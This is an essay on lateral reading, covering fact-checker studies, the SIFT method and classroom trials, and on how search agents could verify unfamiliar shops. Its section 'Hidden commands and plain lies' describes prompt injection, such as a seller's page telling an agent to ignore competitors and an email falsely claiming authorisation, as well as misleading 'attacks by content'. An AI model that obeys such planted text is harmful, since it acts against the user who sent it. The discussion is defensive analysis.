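# Lateral reading as a model for how AI agents verify web pages

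## What lateral reading is and what a browsing agent does

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar web page after a quick look to learn from other sources whether the page, and whoever is behind it, can be trusted. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term after watching professional fact-checkers work, and many teachers now use the method to show students how to judge what they find online. Something similar is becoming necessary for search agents, which are language models that issue searches, open pages and decide when to stop and answer or act. One thing people want these agents to do is buy things.

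Suppose a user asks such an agent for a waxed jacket costing less than £120, and it finds one for £95 at a shop the user has never heard of. The shop's pages are flawless, with sharp photographs, a note from the founder about the family workshop, a returns policy, a street address and forty glowing reviews. The agent has to decide whether to buy the jacket, but all its evidence so far came from the shop's owner, and little of it was expensive to make. The British consumer organisation Which? says in its guide *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams* that a few prompts are now enough to create an entire shop site with text, images and checkout. Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Visual investigation*, reported for ABC News that scores of online sellers use generative AI to pose as struggling small businesses and charge a premium for poorer goods. In late November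 2026, CBS News reported in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday* that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to shops that scammers had built with AI.

### Reading down a page and reading away from it

The term "lateral reading" comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017), a working paper on how 45 people judged live websites. A lateral reader opens several browser tabs, which sit side by side, to look for information about a site elsewhere on the web. A vertical reader stays on the page, reading up and down, and judges it by its design, typos, references, "About" page and quality of reasoning. Vertical reading can be careful and intelligent, but on the open web it relies entirely on evidence chosen by whoever made the page.

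Wineburg and McGrew added two related terms. Taking bearings, a phrase they borrowed from navigation, means learning who runs a site and what they want from visitors before reading it closely. Lateral reading is often the way to do this. Click restraint comes a step earlier, on the search results page. The reader scans the titles, addresses and extracts before choosing which result to open, instead of taking the first. Site owners work hard to push their pages up the list, so a high position is weak evidence of quality.

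A lateral reader considering the jacket would look up the shop on other sites before reading the founder's note. They would check whether the company is registered, whether buyers elsewhere report that a jacket arrived, and whether the photograph of the family workshop also appears on another shop's page. Wineburg and McGrew point out the paradox that a key feature of lateral reading is not reading, since studying a page closely is wasted effort if the page turns out to be a front. Lateral readers need to know which outside sources are usually sound, how search engines order results, and which words to add to a query. Someone who searches only for the shop's name may get a screenful of results from the shop itself.

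### Why checklists favour whoever controls the page

Students used to learn quite different methods, and many still do. The best known is a checklist called CRAAP, for Currency, Relevance, Authority, Accuracy and Purpose, which has 27 questions about a page. In *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), Mike Caulfield, who teaches and writes about digital literacy, traced its criteria to before the web. He found nearly the same list in a series of meetings that health professionals held in December 1978 on how libraries should select health materials. Their eight categories were accuracy, currency, point of view, audience level, scope of coverage, organization, style and format. Librarians with limited budgets needed such criteria to decide what to buy. When the web arrived, they applied the same criteria to websites and then taught them to students.

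Web readers have to consider whether a source is a forgery, which librarians choosing between two reference sets seldom had to do. Caulfield's worked example shows how the checklist fails on the web. A student finds a polished interactive fact-check that accuses a prominent critic of the Kremlin of grave reporting errors. It passes the checklist because it is a few days old, relevant and free of spelling mistakes, it quotes and links to the articles it rebuts, and its purpose is presumably to check facts. But its publisher was FakeCheck, a unit of RT, the Russian outlet that experts regard as a Kremlin propaganda operation. Once a reader knows that, the other answers hardly matter, and the student might have spent twenty minutes on the checklist's questions without finding it out.

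Almost every item on such a checklist is a feature of the page, which the page's owner controls, so a fraudulent shopkeeper could build a site to match the list. Wineburg and McGrew complain that checklists direct students to a site's "most easily manipulated features", and warn that relying on them could make people more vulnerable to scams. *Read Laterally*, a textbook chapter from Whatcom Community College, adds that an untrustworthy owner's description of the site is probably untrustworthy too, and that even an honest owner will give the most favourable version.

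Checklists still have some value for ruling sites out. A shop with no address and a broken returns page gives the buyer good reason to leave. But passing a checklist is weak evidence that a shop is trustworthy, and it gets weaker as clean prose and convincing photographs become easier to produce.

### SIFT, the classroom version

Caulfield's alternative is a short routine for students called SIFT: Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage, Trace claims. He had taught the four moves since 2017. He named them SIFT in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* (Caulfield, 2019) and explained each one a month later in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*.

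Stop has two uses. When readers reach a page, they pause to ask whether they know the source and its reputation, and they don't read or share the page until they do. If the checking later grows too long, they stop again and recall their original task. Reposting a story requires little more than knowing whether the publication is reputable, while serious research may require checking individual claims.

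Investigating the source takes perhaps a minute. Caulfield gives the example of a video on the benefits of milk. Viewers should know before watching if the dairy industry made it, because that affects how they should interpret it, even though it doesn't settle whether the video is accurate. Finding better coverage suits cases where the reader cares about the claim but not about the page that carried it. If an article from a koala charity announces that koalas are extinct, the quickest course may be to ignore the charity and see what better-placed sources report. Tracing means following a quotation, clip or research finding back to its original source to see what was left out.

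Caulfield describes lateral reading as a principle underlying at least two of the four SIFT moves, "maybe three", rather than as a move of its own. The routine is meant to be fast. Check Please's *SIFT*, a short history of the method, puts a typical check at under thirty seconds and describes SIFT as one of the two main ways American universities teach information literacy.

AI search has since led Caulfield to reconsider when readers should check a source. *Look before you leap* argues that people mostly meet unknown sites through search, and that the usual problem is a mismatch between the page they want and the page they open. For example, someone who wants medical opinion on vitamin K and eczema lands, without noticing, on a page that sells skin cream. With an AI system, they can ask for links to medical associations only, or ask about a journal's standing, before opening anything. This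 is sensible advice for a mismatch, but it helps the jacket buyer less, because the fraudulent shop is exactly the kind of page the buyer asked for. It also moves some of the judgement about sources from the reader to the machine.

### The search agent's loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To make a search agent, a developer connects the model to a search tool and runs the two in a loop. On the jacket errand, the model reads the user's request and writes a query, perhaps "men's waxed jacket medium under £120". The search service returns a list of titles and addresses, usually with a snippet of a few lines from each page. The model opens one of the results, and the software adds that page's text to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model can then search again, open another result, or stop and answer, which in this case may mean paying for a jacket.

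Commercial tools vary the pattern a little. OpenAI gives its reasoning models three actions: searching, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, each search result includes an address, a title, the date the site was last updated, and content for the model to read. Claude typically runs one to three searches for a question about a single fact and can run ten or more to compare several things, up to a cap that the developer may set. Microsoft contrasts this kind of agentic search with a simpler mode, in which the model forwards the user's question to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources. The simpler mode doesn't allow lateral reading because the model does not search again after the first results.

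An agentic loop has room for lateral reading, and the search tool needs no changes, because a lateral move is an ordinary search with a different subject. After opening the shop's page, the agent would search for the shop instead of the jacket, pairing its name with a word such as "complaints" or "owner" and skipping results from the shop's own domain. It would exercise click restraint after getting the list of results and before opening the first page. Caulfield's Stop could become a condition on the last decision, for instance that the agent never pays an unknown seller before running at least one search about that seller. Caulfield wrote the moves for people, so applying them to software is an analogy.

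Whether an agent leaves a page to check other sources depends heavily on the model's defaults. Anthropic says Claude searches for things like current prices and information about particular organisations that might have changed, but answers directly when analysing content already in the conversation. A shop page that the agent has just opened arguably fits both descriptions. A model that treats "is this a good buy?" as a question about the text in hand will read vertically, that is, stay on the page, however capable it is. Developers can encourage it to search through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. Anthropic charges one cent per search ($10 per thousand), plus the cost of processing the results. That is trivial beside the price of a £95 jacket, but matters more for an agent that compares forty shops.

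A person can leave a page within seconds having read almost none of it, but an agent that opens a page may receive much of its text at once, including the sales talk, and retain the owner's description of the shop in every later step. Click restraint may therefore matter more for agents than for people. An agent's habits are easier to observe, however. OpenAI's tool logs each action, usually with the query, and can return the full list of addresses the model consulted, so anyone with the log can see whether the agent ever left the shop's site.

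### Hidden commands and plain lies

Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines this as instructions that someone places in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction to follow. Fortune (2025) explained in an article on AI browsers that an agent can read such sentences even when they are invisible to a human visitor.

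*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes a different danger, an attack that misleads an agent with false or biased information and contains no instructions. Schlichtkrull compares two versions of an airline-ticket page. In the prompt injection, the seller offers tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the attack by content, the seller offers tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket will calculate that this one really costs £10 and buy it, following only its user's instructions. If the seller never pays the refund, the user has paid £90 more than the page promised.

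A filter that scans pages for hidden commands has a fair chance of catching the order to ignore competitors, because the order is in the text and does not belong in a price list. The false refund promise contains no command to detect, and an honest airline running an odd promotion could publish the same sentence. A filter that sees only the text must treat both pages the same way, so it either lets the false promise through or blocks the honest seller. Training on more examples cannot help it distinguish identical inputs. Even where the wording differs, the differences are a poor guide. Schlichtkrull notes that true and false claims generally cannot be told apart by surface form, and that generative AI can imitate the style of truthful writing. Making agents ignore whatever pages try to persuade them of would not work either, since an agent that learned nothing from pages would be useless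 for search.

In practice the two kinds of attack overlap. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to deceive people. In one example, an email contained instructions written to look like routine office business, along with a false statement that the assistant had full authorization to carry them out. OpenAI writes that for filters placed between an agent and the web, catching such an attack becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". The company's response is partly to limit the damage, for example by asking the user to confirm before the agent sends private information to a third party. That helps when the transfer itself looks strange. But a purchase always sends money and an address to a third party, and a user who knows no more about the shop than the agent does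 will probably click "confirm".

The honest refund offer differs from the dishonest one in whether earlier customers got their money back, and an agent cannot determine this from the seller's page. Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need to look for outside evidence about both the claim and its source, and he proposes a verification pipeline borrowed from research on automated fact-checking. For the jacket, the pipeline would start with a search for people who have already bought one.

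## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites

The evidence for lateral reading begins with Wineburg and McGrew's study of 45 people. Their team recorded the participants' screens and asked them to think aloud. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations. Ten were historians with doctorates who taught at colleges and universities in California and Washington state. The other 25 were first-year Stanford undergraduates aged 18 or 19.

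The researchers expected all three groups to be good at judging unfamiliar websites. Historians spend their careers asking who wrote a document and why, and the students attended Stanford, which rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. "It's the opposite of a random sample," Wineburg says in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*. Including students also tested the popular belief that people who grew up online know how to find the truth there. Wineburg and McGrew (2016) had already disputed that belief in *Why Students Can’t Google Their Way to the Truth*.

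### How the sessions worked

Each session took about 45 minutes and covered six tasks. Wineburg and McGrew report three in detail and describe the findings from the other three as broadly consistent. Participants used a laptop with an ordinary internet connection. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded them that they could open new tabs, leave the site or do anything else they normally would, so they had no reason to think they had to stay on the page.

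Participants had only five minutes for each of two paediatrics sites, five for a site about the minimum wage (plus up to three more after a hint), and five to find out who had paid for a lawsuit. Wineburg and McGrew defend these limits by arguing that people rarely spend long on a web page. They cite Microsoft researchers who found that visitors stayed no more than 70 seconds on 80% of some 206,000 pages.

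To score the answers, the team wrote a rubric for each task after extensive piloting with doctoral students and professors. McGrew and a research assistant who had not helped write the rubrics both scored about a quarter of the data and agreed 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. This shows that two people could apply the rubrics consistently, but not that the rubrics rewarded the right answers, which was disputed for the first task.

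The averages for the three tasks were as follows. The times for leaving the College's page cover only the participants who left it.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics: score for the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Paediatrics: score for the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
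| Minimum wage: score before the hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the site's parent organisation | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Participants who found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Time they took to find the firm | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Lawsuit: score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

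### Two groups of paediatricians

In the first task, participants compared articles on school bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a socially conservative group that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article advises schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on any particular group of pupils. Wineburg and McGrew contrasted this advice with evidence that LGBT pupils are bullied more than their classmates.

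An answer earned two points for a specific, correct and well-founded description of a site, one for a vague or undecided verdict, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two organisations as equally trustworthy.

Every fact-checker got full marks on both sites. Checker C spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing the organisation's name into Google. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to a Boston Globe story and to criticism from the Southern Poverty Law Center and the American Civil Liberties Union. When he returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, he stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out". He now took it as code for the children most likely to be bullied, such as gay pupils and pupils of colour, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

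Most of the historians read the article closely and learned almost nothing about the College. They liked the logo, the .org address and the scientific abstract. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, generally judging them by the names of the journals. Historian K saw *Pediatrics* in the list and said she trusted the College "a little bit more". Four of the article's ten references were not to journals. Two led to Yahoo News blogs, one to an online dictionary and one to an advocacy group, the Alliance Defense Fund.

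Butler, Sargent and Smith correctly tell students in *Introduction to College Research* that only half the historians identified the reliable website. The other half equivocated, often saying that both sites were reliable, and none chose the College. The students preferred the College by 60% to 20%. Nine of the 25 students never left its page, and those who did tended to follow links that interested them. One student admired the bullet points and the absence of banner advertisements, and another guessed from the .org address that a government agency might have subsidised the site. Only three students learned what the College stood for, two of them by accident.

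This task is not a pure test of lateral reading, because the College states its views openly on its own site. Historian H, one of the two historians who did well, worked out its leanings by following a link from its "Resources" page to Focus on the Family, an evangelical organisation. Checkers A and D began with the College's "About Us" page. All three wanted to know who was behind the article before they read it, and they could find part of the answer without leaving the site. The second task was harder for anyone who stayed on the site, because its owner had left out the crucial fact.

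### Checker A and Historian K

Participants opened an article on minimumwage.com called "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu", which argues that raising American wages as Denmark has done would make food more expensive and jobs scarcer. The site's "About" page names its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, and describes it as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Neither site discloses that both organisations are the work of Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants scored 0 if they judged the site by its surface features, 2 if they found the Institute but accepted its description of itself, and 4 if they named the firm.

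Checker A looked at the article for six seconds, clicked "About" and learned the Institute's name. She opened the Institute's site in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page and went to "About Us", which described it as a non-profit research organisation founded in 1991. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said. Just over half a minute later, she opened another tab and searched Google for the Institute.

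She read the extracts under the results, skipped the first four and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations. It listed the Institute as one of several front groups that a PR firm had created. She scrolled to a quotation from a New York Times reporter who had visited the Institute and seen no evidence that it had an office. One minute and 27 seconds into the task, she clicked the citation for that quotation, which led to a National Public Radio story. Instead of reading the whole story, she searched it for the Institute's name to see whether it supported the SourceWatch entry. Shortly after the two-minute mark, she concluded that the Institute had no employees of its own and was staffed by the PR firm. She then went back to minimumwage.com, most of which she had not read.

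When Checker A clicked on the citation, she was doing what Caulfield calls tracing. This was useful because it confirmed that SourceWatch had quoted the reporter accurately, but it did not give her a second independent source, since SourceWatch and the radio story both relied on the same reporter's visit. On average, the checkers visited six sites before deciding.

Historian K also left the page, about a minute into the task. She searched for "minimum wage.com", with a space and no other terms. Every result came from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?" and again got nothing useful. Then she gave up searching, went back to the original site and opened its "Research" tab to assess the research herself. Wineburg and McGrew say she needed quotation marks around the name and an extra term such as "funding" or "who is behind".

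Historian K was right to search for the site's owner, but the search didn't help her because the owner had picked a name that is also the name of the topic, and a loose search for one brings up the other. An agent that searched carelessly for a fraudulent shop called Waxed Jackets Direct would have the same problem. Larger experiments have since found a similar problem with news. Between late 2019 and 2022, researchers asked thousands of people online to classify recent articles as true, false or unclear, and prompted some of them to use a search engine first. The experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), found that searching can make people more likely to believe misinformation. According to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, queries that reuse keywords from a misleading article are especially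 likely to lead people astray.

Readers who search well must still interpret what they find. In *Measuring what matters*, a study of how to assess these skills, ninth-graders who had taken lessons in lateral reading judged a website that denies that humans are responsible for climate change. Some of them left the site, found that large companies such as Exxon Mobil had funded the organisation behind it, and took the funding as a sign of credibility.

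### Who paid for a lawsuit

In the third task, participants read a short printed news item about Vergara v. California, a case in which nine school pupils sued the state over its teacher tenure rules. The researchers then told them that the pupils' legal bill was more than a million dollars and gave them five minutes to find out who had paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the organisation Students Matter.

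On this task, the students were the fastest and the fact-checkers the slowest. Student 17 searched for the name of the case, looked briefly at the Students Matter site and then opened vergaratrial.com, which a teachers' union had created. He found Welch's name there after 34 seconds and accepted it without commenting on whose site it was.

Checker D took 50 seconds. She first changed her query to look for court records, but after seeing the results decided she preferred press reports. She showed click restraint, reading the results for nearly 20 seconds before opening any. She skipped the union's site and the first three results, which were all connected to Students Matter. She opened articles from three news organisations and the Wikipedia entry in separate tabs while keeping her eyes on the results page. She then used Wikipedia's contents menu to jump to the section on the litigants, where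 she found Welch, and searched for his name in a Washington Post article to confirm it.

Historian N also started with Wikipedia, but he followed its references to the original court brief and studied it for nearly three minutes. Historians learn to look for primary sources, and the brief would have been a sensible place to start a history of the case. But the brief never mentioned Welch, and the historian ran out of time without finding the name.

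Wineburg and McGrew scored this task partly on method. Participants got 1 point for finding Welch on a questionable site, 3 for finding him in an established source such as a major newspaper, and 4 for confirming an established source with another. The gap between the fact-checkers' average of 3.6 and the students' 2.3 therefore largely reflects the checkers' better sources and additional checking. Student 17 and Checker D both gave the correct name. The union's site was right in this case, but the extra 16 seconds would have mattered if it had been wrong.

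The statistics for this task are also the weakest of the three. Wineburg and McGrew give the same overall test value as for the College's site in the first task, which is probably a copying error. The only difference they then report between groups is between fact-checkers and students, at p = .016, compared with p < .001 in the paediatrics task.

### Habit, knowledge and circumstance

The differences between groups in the first two tasks are too large to easily attribute to chance, even with ten people in a group. It is much less certain how far they extend beyond the few sites used. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that small samples exaggerate differences and that other sites might have produced different results. They also acknowledge that it must feel odd to be watched by researchers while judging a page someone else has chosen.

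The time limits favoured anyone with a quick method. Wineburg and McGrew say participants would surely have reached better conclusions with an hour for each task, but they think such a test would have little to do with how people use the web. Their second point seems right for a person with a phone, but less obviously so for a historian writing a book or an agent that can run many searches in a minute.

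A bigger difficulty is that the fact-checkers already read laterally without being told to, and they differed from the other participants in other ways, any of which could explain part of their success. They knew which outlets lean left or right, wrote better queries, and could lose their jobs over mistakes. Their average age was 34, compared with 47 for the historians. Eight of them worked in New York or Washington, where a journalist may well have come across industry front groups before.

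The results for two of the historians help a little in separating the effect of reading laterally from that of being a fact-checker. Historians H and S left the College's page within half a minute and minimumwage.com after an average of 26 seconds, while the other eight historians spent over two minutes on the latter. Both took bearings early and judged the sites well. They had the same training as the other historians, so judging the sites well evidently did not require being a fact-checker. But two people are too few to establish cause, and trials that teach the habit to some students and not to others are better suited to doing so.

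Subject knowledge probably matters too. According to an article in HeraldNet, the historians struggled with topics on which they had little expertise, such as bullying and the minimum wage. *Internet or Archive?*, a later paper by McGrew, compared fact-checkers, historians and college students as they researched a contentious claim about history and politics. On this task, both the historians and the fact-checkers found reliable information efficiently. The research may come from the same sessions as the 2017 paper, because one of the tasks that paper left out was a web search on a historical question.

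The fact-checkers were not paediatricians or economists either, so ignorance of the topic cannot fully explain the difference in performance. They were familiar with news organisations and advocacy groups, which was the knowledge these tasks required. Historians have equivalent knowledge for historical questions.

### The College's objection

The American College of Pediatricians replied in November 2017 with *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*. Its primary author was Den Trumbull, who had also written the article on bullying. Trumbull calls the fact-checkers "opinion checkers" who ignored the article's text and references and absorbed hostile views from the Southern Poverty Law Center, the American Civil Liberties Union and Wikipedia. He argues that a medical statement should be judged by the evidence for it, not by the popularity of whoever issued it. He notes that the people who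 spent longest with the article had a higher opinion of it. He also complains that the paper was not peer reviewed and that phrases such as "virulently anti-gay" show the researchers' bias.

This is partly correct. Checker C learned who had produced the article and what they wanted, but not whether anti-bullying programmes work better when they name the groups most at risk. Trumbull cites a 2016 paper to support the College's position on that question, and the College's reputation does not affect whether the paper is right. The rubric also gave no points to anyone who rated the two organisations as equally trustworthy. A participant who shared the College's outlook could have read everything the fact-checkers read and still scored zero. A reader who always sides with the larger and better-known organisation will be wrong whenever that organisation is wrong.

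Other parts of Trumbull's account are inaccurate. McGrew and Wineburg later published the research in an academic journal, Teachers College Record, as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). Trumbull writes that the historians and students concluded that the College's statement was more reliable, but no historian preferred it. He also credits close readers with scientific checking that they generally did not do. Historian M called the article "pretty reliable" because a doctor had signed it and it cited experts, but did not verify either point. It is reasonable to want claims judged on their evidence, but hardly anyone in the study examined it.

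The other two tasks provide the best reply to Trumbull's criticism. Who runs minimumwage.com is a question of fact, so supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage should agree on the answer, and the fact-checkers did far better on it than anyone else. In the lawsuit task, participants lost points for relying on the teachers' union just as they did for relying on Welch's own organisation. Participants could also learn about the College without using hostile sources. Historian S identified it as heavily ideological after clicking on a headline from Breitbart, a right-wing outlet, in which the College called a ruling on same-sex marriage a tragedy for children. Trumbull's criticism therefore limits what the first task can show about whether the article was true, but does little to weaken the evidence about finding a site's owner.

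### Other people's investigations

The fact-checkers could be quick because journalists had already investigated the organizations. The Boston Globe had written about the College's research agenda in 2005, and Salon had exposed the Employment Policies Institute in 2013. A New York Times reporter had also gone to look for the Institute's office in person, and Checker A found his account of what he saw there after two minutes of searching.

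Fact-checkers also do slow investigative work themselves. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* cites ethnographic research by Graves, who divided their job into five steps: choosing claims, contacting the speaker, tracing false claims, dealing with experts and showing the work. Wineburg and McGrew observed something closer to the first few minutes of this process, before anyone contacts the speaker. Lateral reading is a fast way to find the results of an investigation, so it depends on someone having already done one.

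The choice of sites hid how much the fact-checkers depended on accurate outside sources. To score the answers, Wineburg and McGrew needed to know who was behind each site, and they took much of that from the same reporting that the fact-checkers later found. Their account of Berman and Company, for example, cites the New York Times and Salon. If that reporting had been wrong, the fact-checkers and the scoring key would both have been wrong. Nothing suggests it was, since the reporting was specific and came from several outlets. But accurate outside evidence existed for every site, and a competent search could find it. The results therefore don't show how Checker A would have done with a site that nobody had investigated, or with one whose owner had also written the outside sources.

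A shop that opened last month may well be a site of the first kind. A search for its name and "complaints" could find nothing whether or not the owner is honest. A lateral reader could also look up the company's registration or check who registered the web address (one of the tasks Wineburg and McGrew left out of their paper). These checks might expose a clumsy fraud, but they wouldn't show whether any customer had received a jacket.

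## Classroom trials of teaching lateral reading

If the fact-checkers did so well because they left the page, other people should judge websites better once they learn to do the same. Few people do this unprompted. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in an article also called *Lateral reading*, describe a 2019 survey of 3,446 American high-school students. Just over half accepted a Facebook video as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, although a search for "2016 voter fraud video" would have shown them that it came from Russia.

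Several research teams have since taught lateral reading to school and university students and tested them afterwards. The results are encouraging but easy to overstate, because students who leave a page more often don't necessarily judge it any better, and a good test score doesn't show that they check sources at home.

| Trial | Teaching | Students | Compared with | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
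| Nebraska high schools | 6 hours | 271 | 228 in ordinary government classes | End of semester |
| University civics course | 6 class sessions and 3 homework assignments | 136 | 94 in ordinary sections with the same instructors | About two weeks after the last session |
| Online nutrition course | 4 hours | 87 | Their own earlier scores | After the last module |
| Georgia State University | 2½ hours | 3,488 | Their own earlier scores | End of semester |
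| Swedish upper secondary school | About half an hour and a discussion | 182 | 79 in classes without the workshop | Three months later |

### Six lessons in Nebraska

The Nebraska trial took place in 2019 in Lincoln's public high schools, in a required government course. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six lessons from Civic Online Reasoning, a free curriculum that the Stanford group built from its observations of fact-checkers. The researchers trained the students' own teachers, who then gave the lessons over three months. According to Sawchuk (2020), in *A ‘Good News’ Story*, the researchers randomly chose three of the district's six high schools to receive the lessons.

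Students took a test at the start and end of the semester, with the same questions but different material. One question showed a climate change website that fossil fuel companies had paid for. Another asked students to choose between a well-referenced Wikipedia article and a page with a university address. In the second test, that page belonged to an individual and carried material from the National Rifle Association. A third question showed an anonymous photograph of flowers supposedly deformed by the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The right response was that there wasn't enough information to judge, so the total score covers more than lateral reading.

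Sawchuk reports that in an early analysis of about 460 students, those who took the lessons gained about two and a half points on a 14-point scale, while the others gained just over half a point. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the lessons doubled students' scores, but that they still earned only half the available points. These accounts don't quite match, since a gain of two and a half points that doubled students' scores would bring them to only five out of 14, well short of half. The scoring or the sample may have changed between the two.

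With only three schools on each side, one unusually good group of teachers could noticeably affect the results, although the published analysis accounts for the grouping. The comparison students had no lessons on judging sources, so the trial shows that six hours of this teaching worked better than none, but not that it worked better than six hours with a checklist or some other method. The researchers were also testing their own curriculum, though Cyndy Scheibe, a psychologist at Ithaca College who had no part in the trial, told Sawchuk that it was soundly designed. Some preliminary evidence suggested that Black students and students who didn't speak English at home improved less than their classmates.

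### The university courses

McGrew and colleagues had already tried a shorter course with university students, reported in *Improving students' web savvy* (2019). One class session taught students to use lateral reading to learn about a source, and the other taught them to examine evidence and verify claims. Students who took the course were more likely to improve than those in a comparison group, but *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* describes the gains as modest.

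That description comes from Brodsky and colleagues, who ran a larger and longer trial as part of the Digital Polarization Initiative, an effort by eleven American colleges and universities to teach lateral reading. Four instructors at a public university in the north-eastern United States each taught the Initiative's material to at least one section of a first-year civics course and the ordinary course to another. Over three class sessions, students learned four moves that Caulfield had devised before SIFT: look for trusted work, find the original, investigate the source and, if the search stalls, circle back and start again. They also learned techniques such as adding "Wikipedia" to a search for an organisation's name. In three more sessions and three homework assignments, they practised on real articles, posts and photographs about immigration.

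In the test, students rated their trust in four pieces of online content and explained each rating. Some of the content was accurate, including a news report that a school district had armed its students with rocks, so a student who distrusted everything would have done badly. An explanation earned one point if it only described or reacted to the content, three if the student had searched elsewhere but reached the wrong conclusion, and four if the student had searched elsewhere and reached the right one.

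Before the course, only 7% of all the students got full marks on at least one problem. Afterwards, 61% of those who had taken the lessons did, and their average score was 2.22, compared with 1.15 in the ordinary sections. The two groups had started almost level, at 1.21 and 1.22, so the lessons clearly had an effect. But the average student who took them got full marks on only about one problem in four. The success rate was 44% on the fake-news problem and 14% on the problem that asked students to consider who had produced a tweet or video. Of the four problems, this last one is probably the closest to judging an unfamiliar shop.

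The scores depended on what students wrote, because the researchers did not record their browsing. A student who searched but explained the answer only in terms of the article could score one. Students who had taken the lessons had more reason to write "I looked it up", so the scoring may have exaggerated the difference in how much the two groups searched. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since full marks also required a correct judgement.

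Students' descriptions of their habits did not reliably match what they did. Before the course, they reported using lateral reading strategies somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but almost none used them on the test. Among students who took the lessons, those who read laterally on the final test had reported doing so no more often than those who didn't. The two groups also did not differ in their general knowledge of how the media work. Students already answered 74% of the questions about this correctly before the lessons.

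The nutrition course is the clearest example of students leaving a page to check it but still misjudging it. Breakstone and colleagues added four one-hour modules to the online course in the summer of 2020, and average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. In one task, students judged a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change. Before the modules, three of the 87 students left the site to consult another source, and two of those three rightly questioned the site's credibility. Afterwards, 67 students left the site, but only 36 of them rightly questioned its credibility. The other 31 either decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

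The modules got most of the class to look elsewhere, but little more than half of those who looked drew the right conclusion. That was still a large improvement on two students out of 87. The practice examples had all been about nutrition, so the students were applying the method to a new subject. But the trial had no comparison group, and its instructions reminded students that they could open a new tab and search, so it can't show how many would have done so without the reminder.

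More recent work has made lateral reading easier to teach on a large scale. At Georgia State University, 3,488 students worked through six short online modules in an American government course, and their instructors only had to add the modules to the schedule. Scores rose by 18% over the semester, according to the Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the modules rather than from a semester of studying politics or from having seen the test before. In Canada, 2,278 middle and high school students completed a similar curriculum called CTRL-F. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) found in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that it increased both students' preference for lateral reading and their use of it.

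### Whether the habit lasts

All of these trials tested students during or at the end of the course, usually on an assignment from the same instructor. The Breakstone and Brodsky teams both say they don't know whether the improvement lasts or whether students check sources in everyday life. Earlier research cited by Brodsky's team gives some reason for doubt, since it found that adults rarely search even when researchers tell them they can, and that those who do usually don't go past the results page.

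Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested for a lasting effect and found none. At a Swedish school, some classes spent about half an hour on the News Evaluator, a workshop that teaches students to check news with digital tools, and then discussed it with their teacher. Three months later, the students judged two Facebook posts with pictures and text that they could look up. They did not do significantly better than students in the comparison classes, although they may have become slightly more willing to trust the post that was true (p = 0.056). Only 13% said they had used Google, reverse image search or any other aid, compared with 12% before the workshop and 15% in the comparison classes.

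Some classes at the school also had subject-specific workshops, several of which included lateral reading exercises. The science workshop, for instance, taught students to compare sources on climate change and vaccines. The workshops had no significant lasting effect either.

An earlier study of the News Evaluator had found a fairly large effect a few days after the workshop. Nygren and Efimova did not test students straight after the workshop, so the students at this school may have learned the skill and then lost it, or they may never have learned it. The school's administrators assigned classes to the groups, and the researchers could not properly control the randomisation. They had also hoped for 1,000 students but got complete data for only 459, so they could have missed a modest effect. The half-hour workshop was also much shorter than the six hours that students had in Nebraska. The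 study is a good reason not to expect the effect of a single lesson to last, but it is still unknown whether the effect of a longer course would.

### Students who don't know how to search

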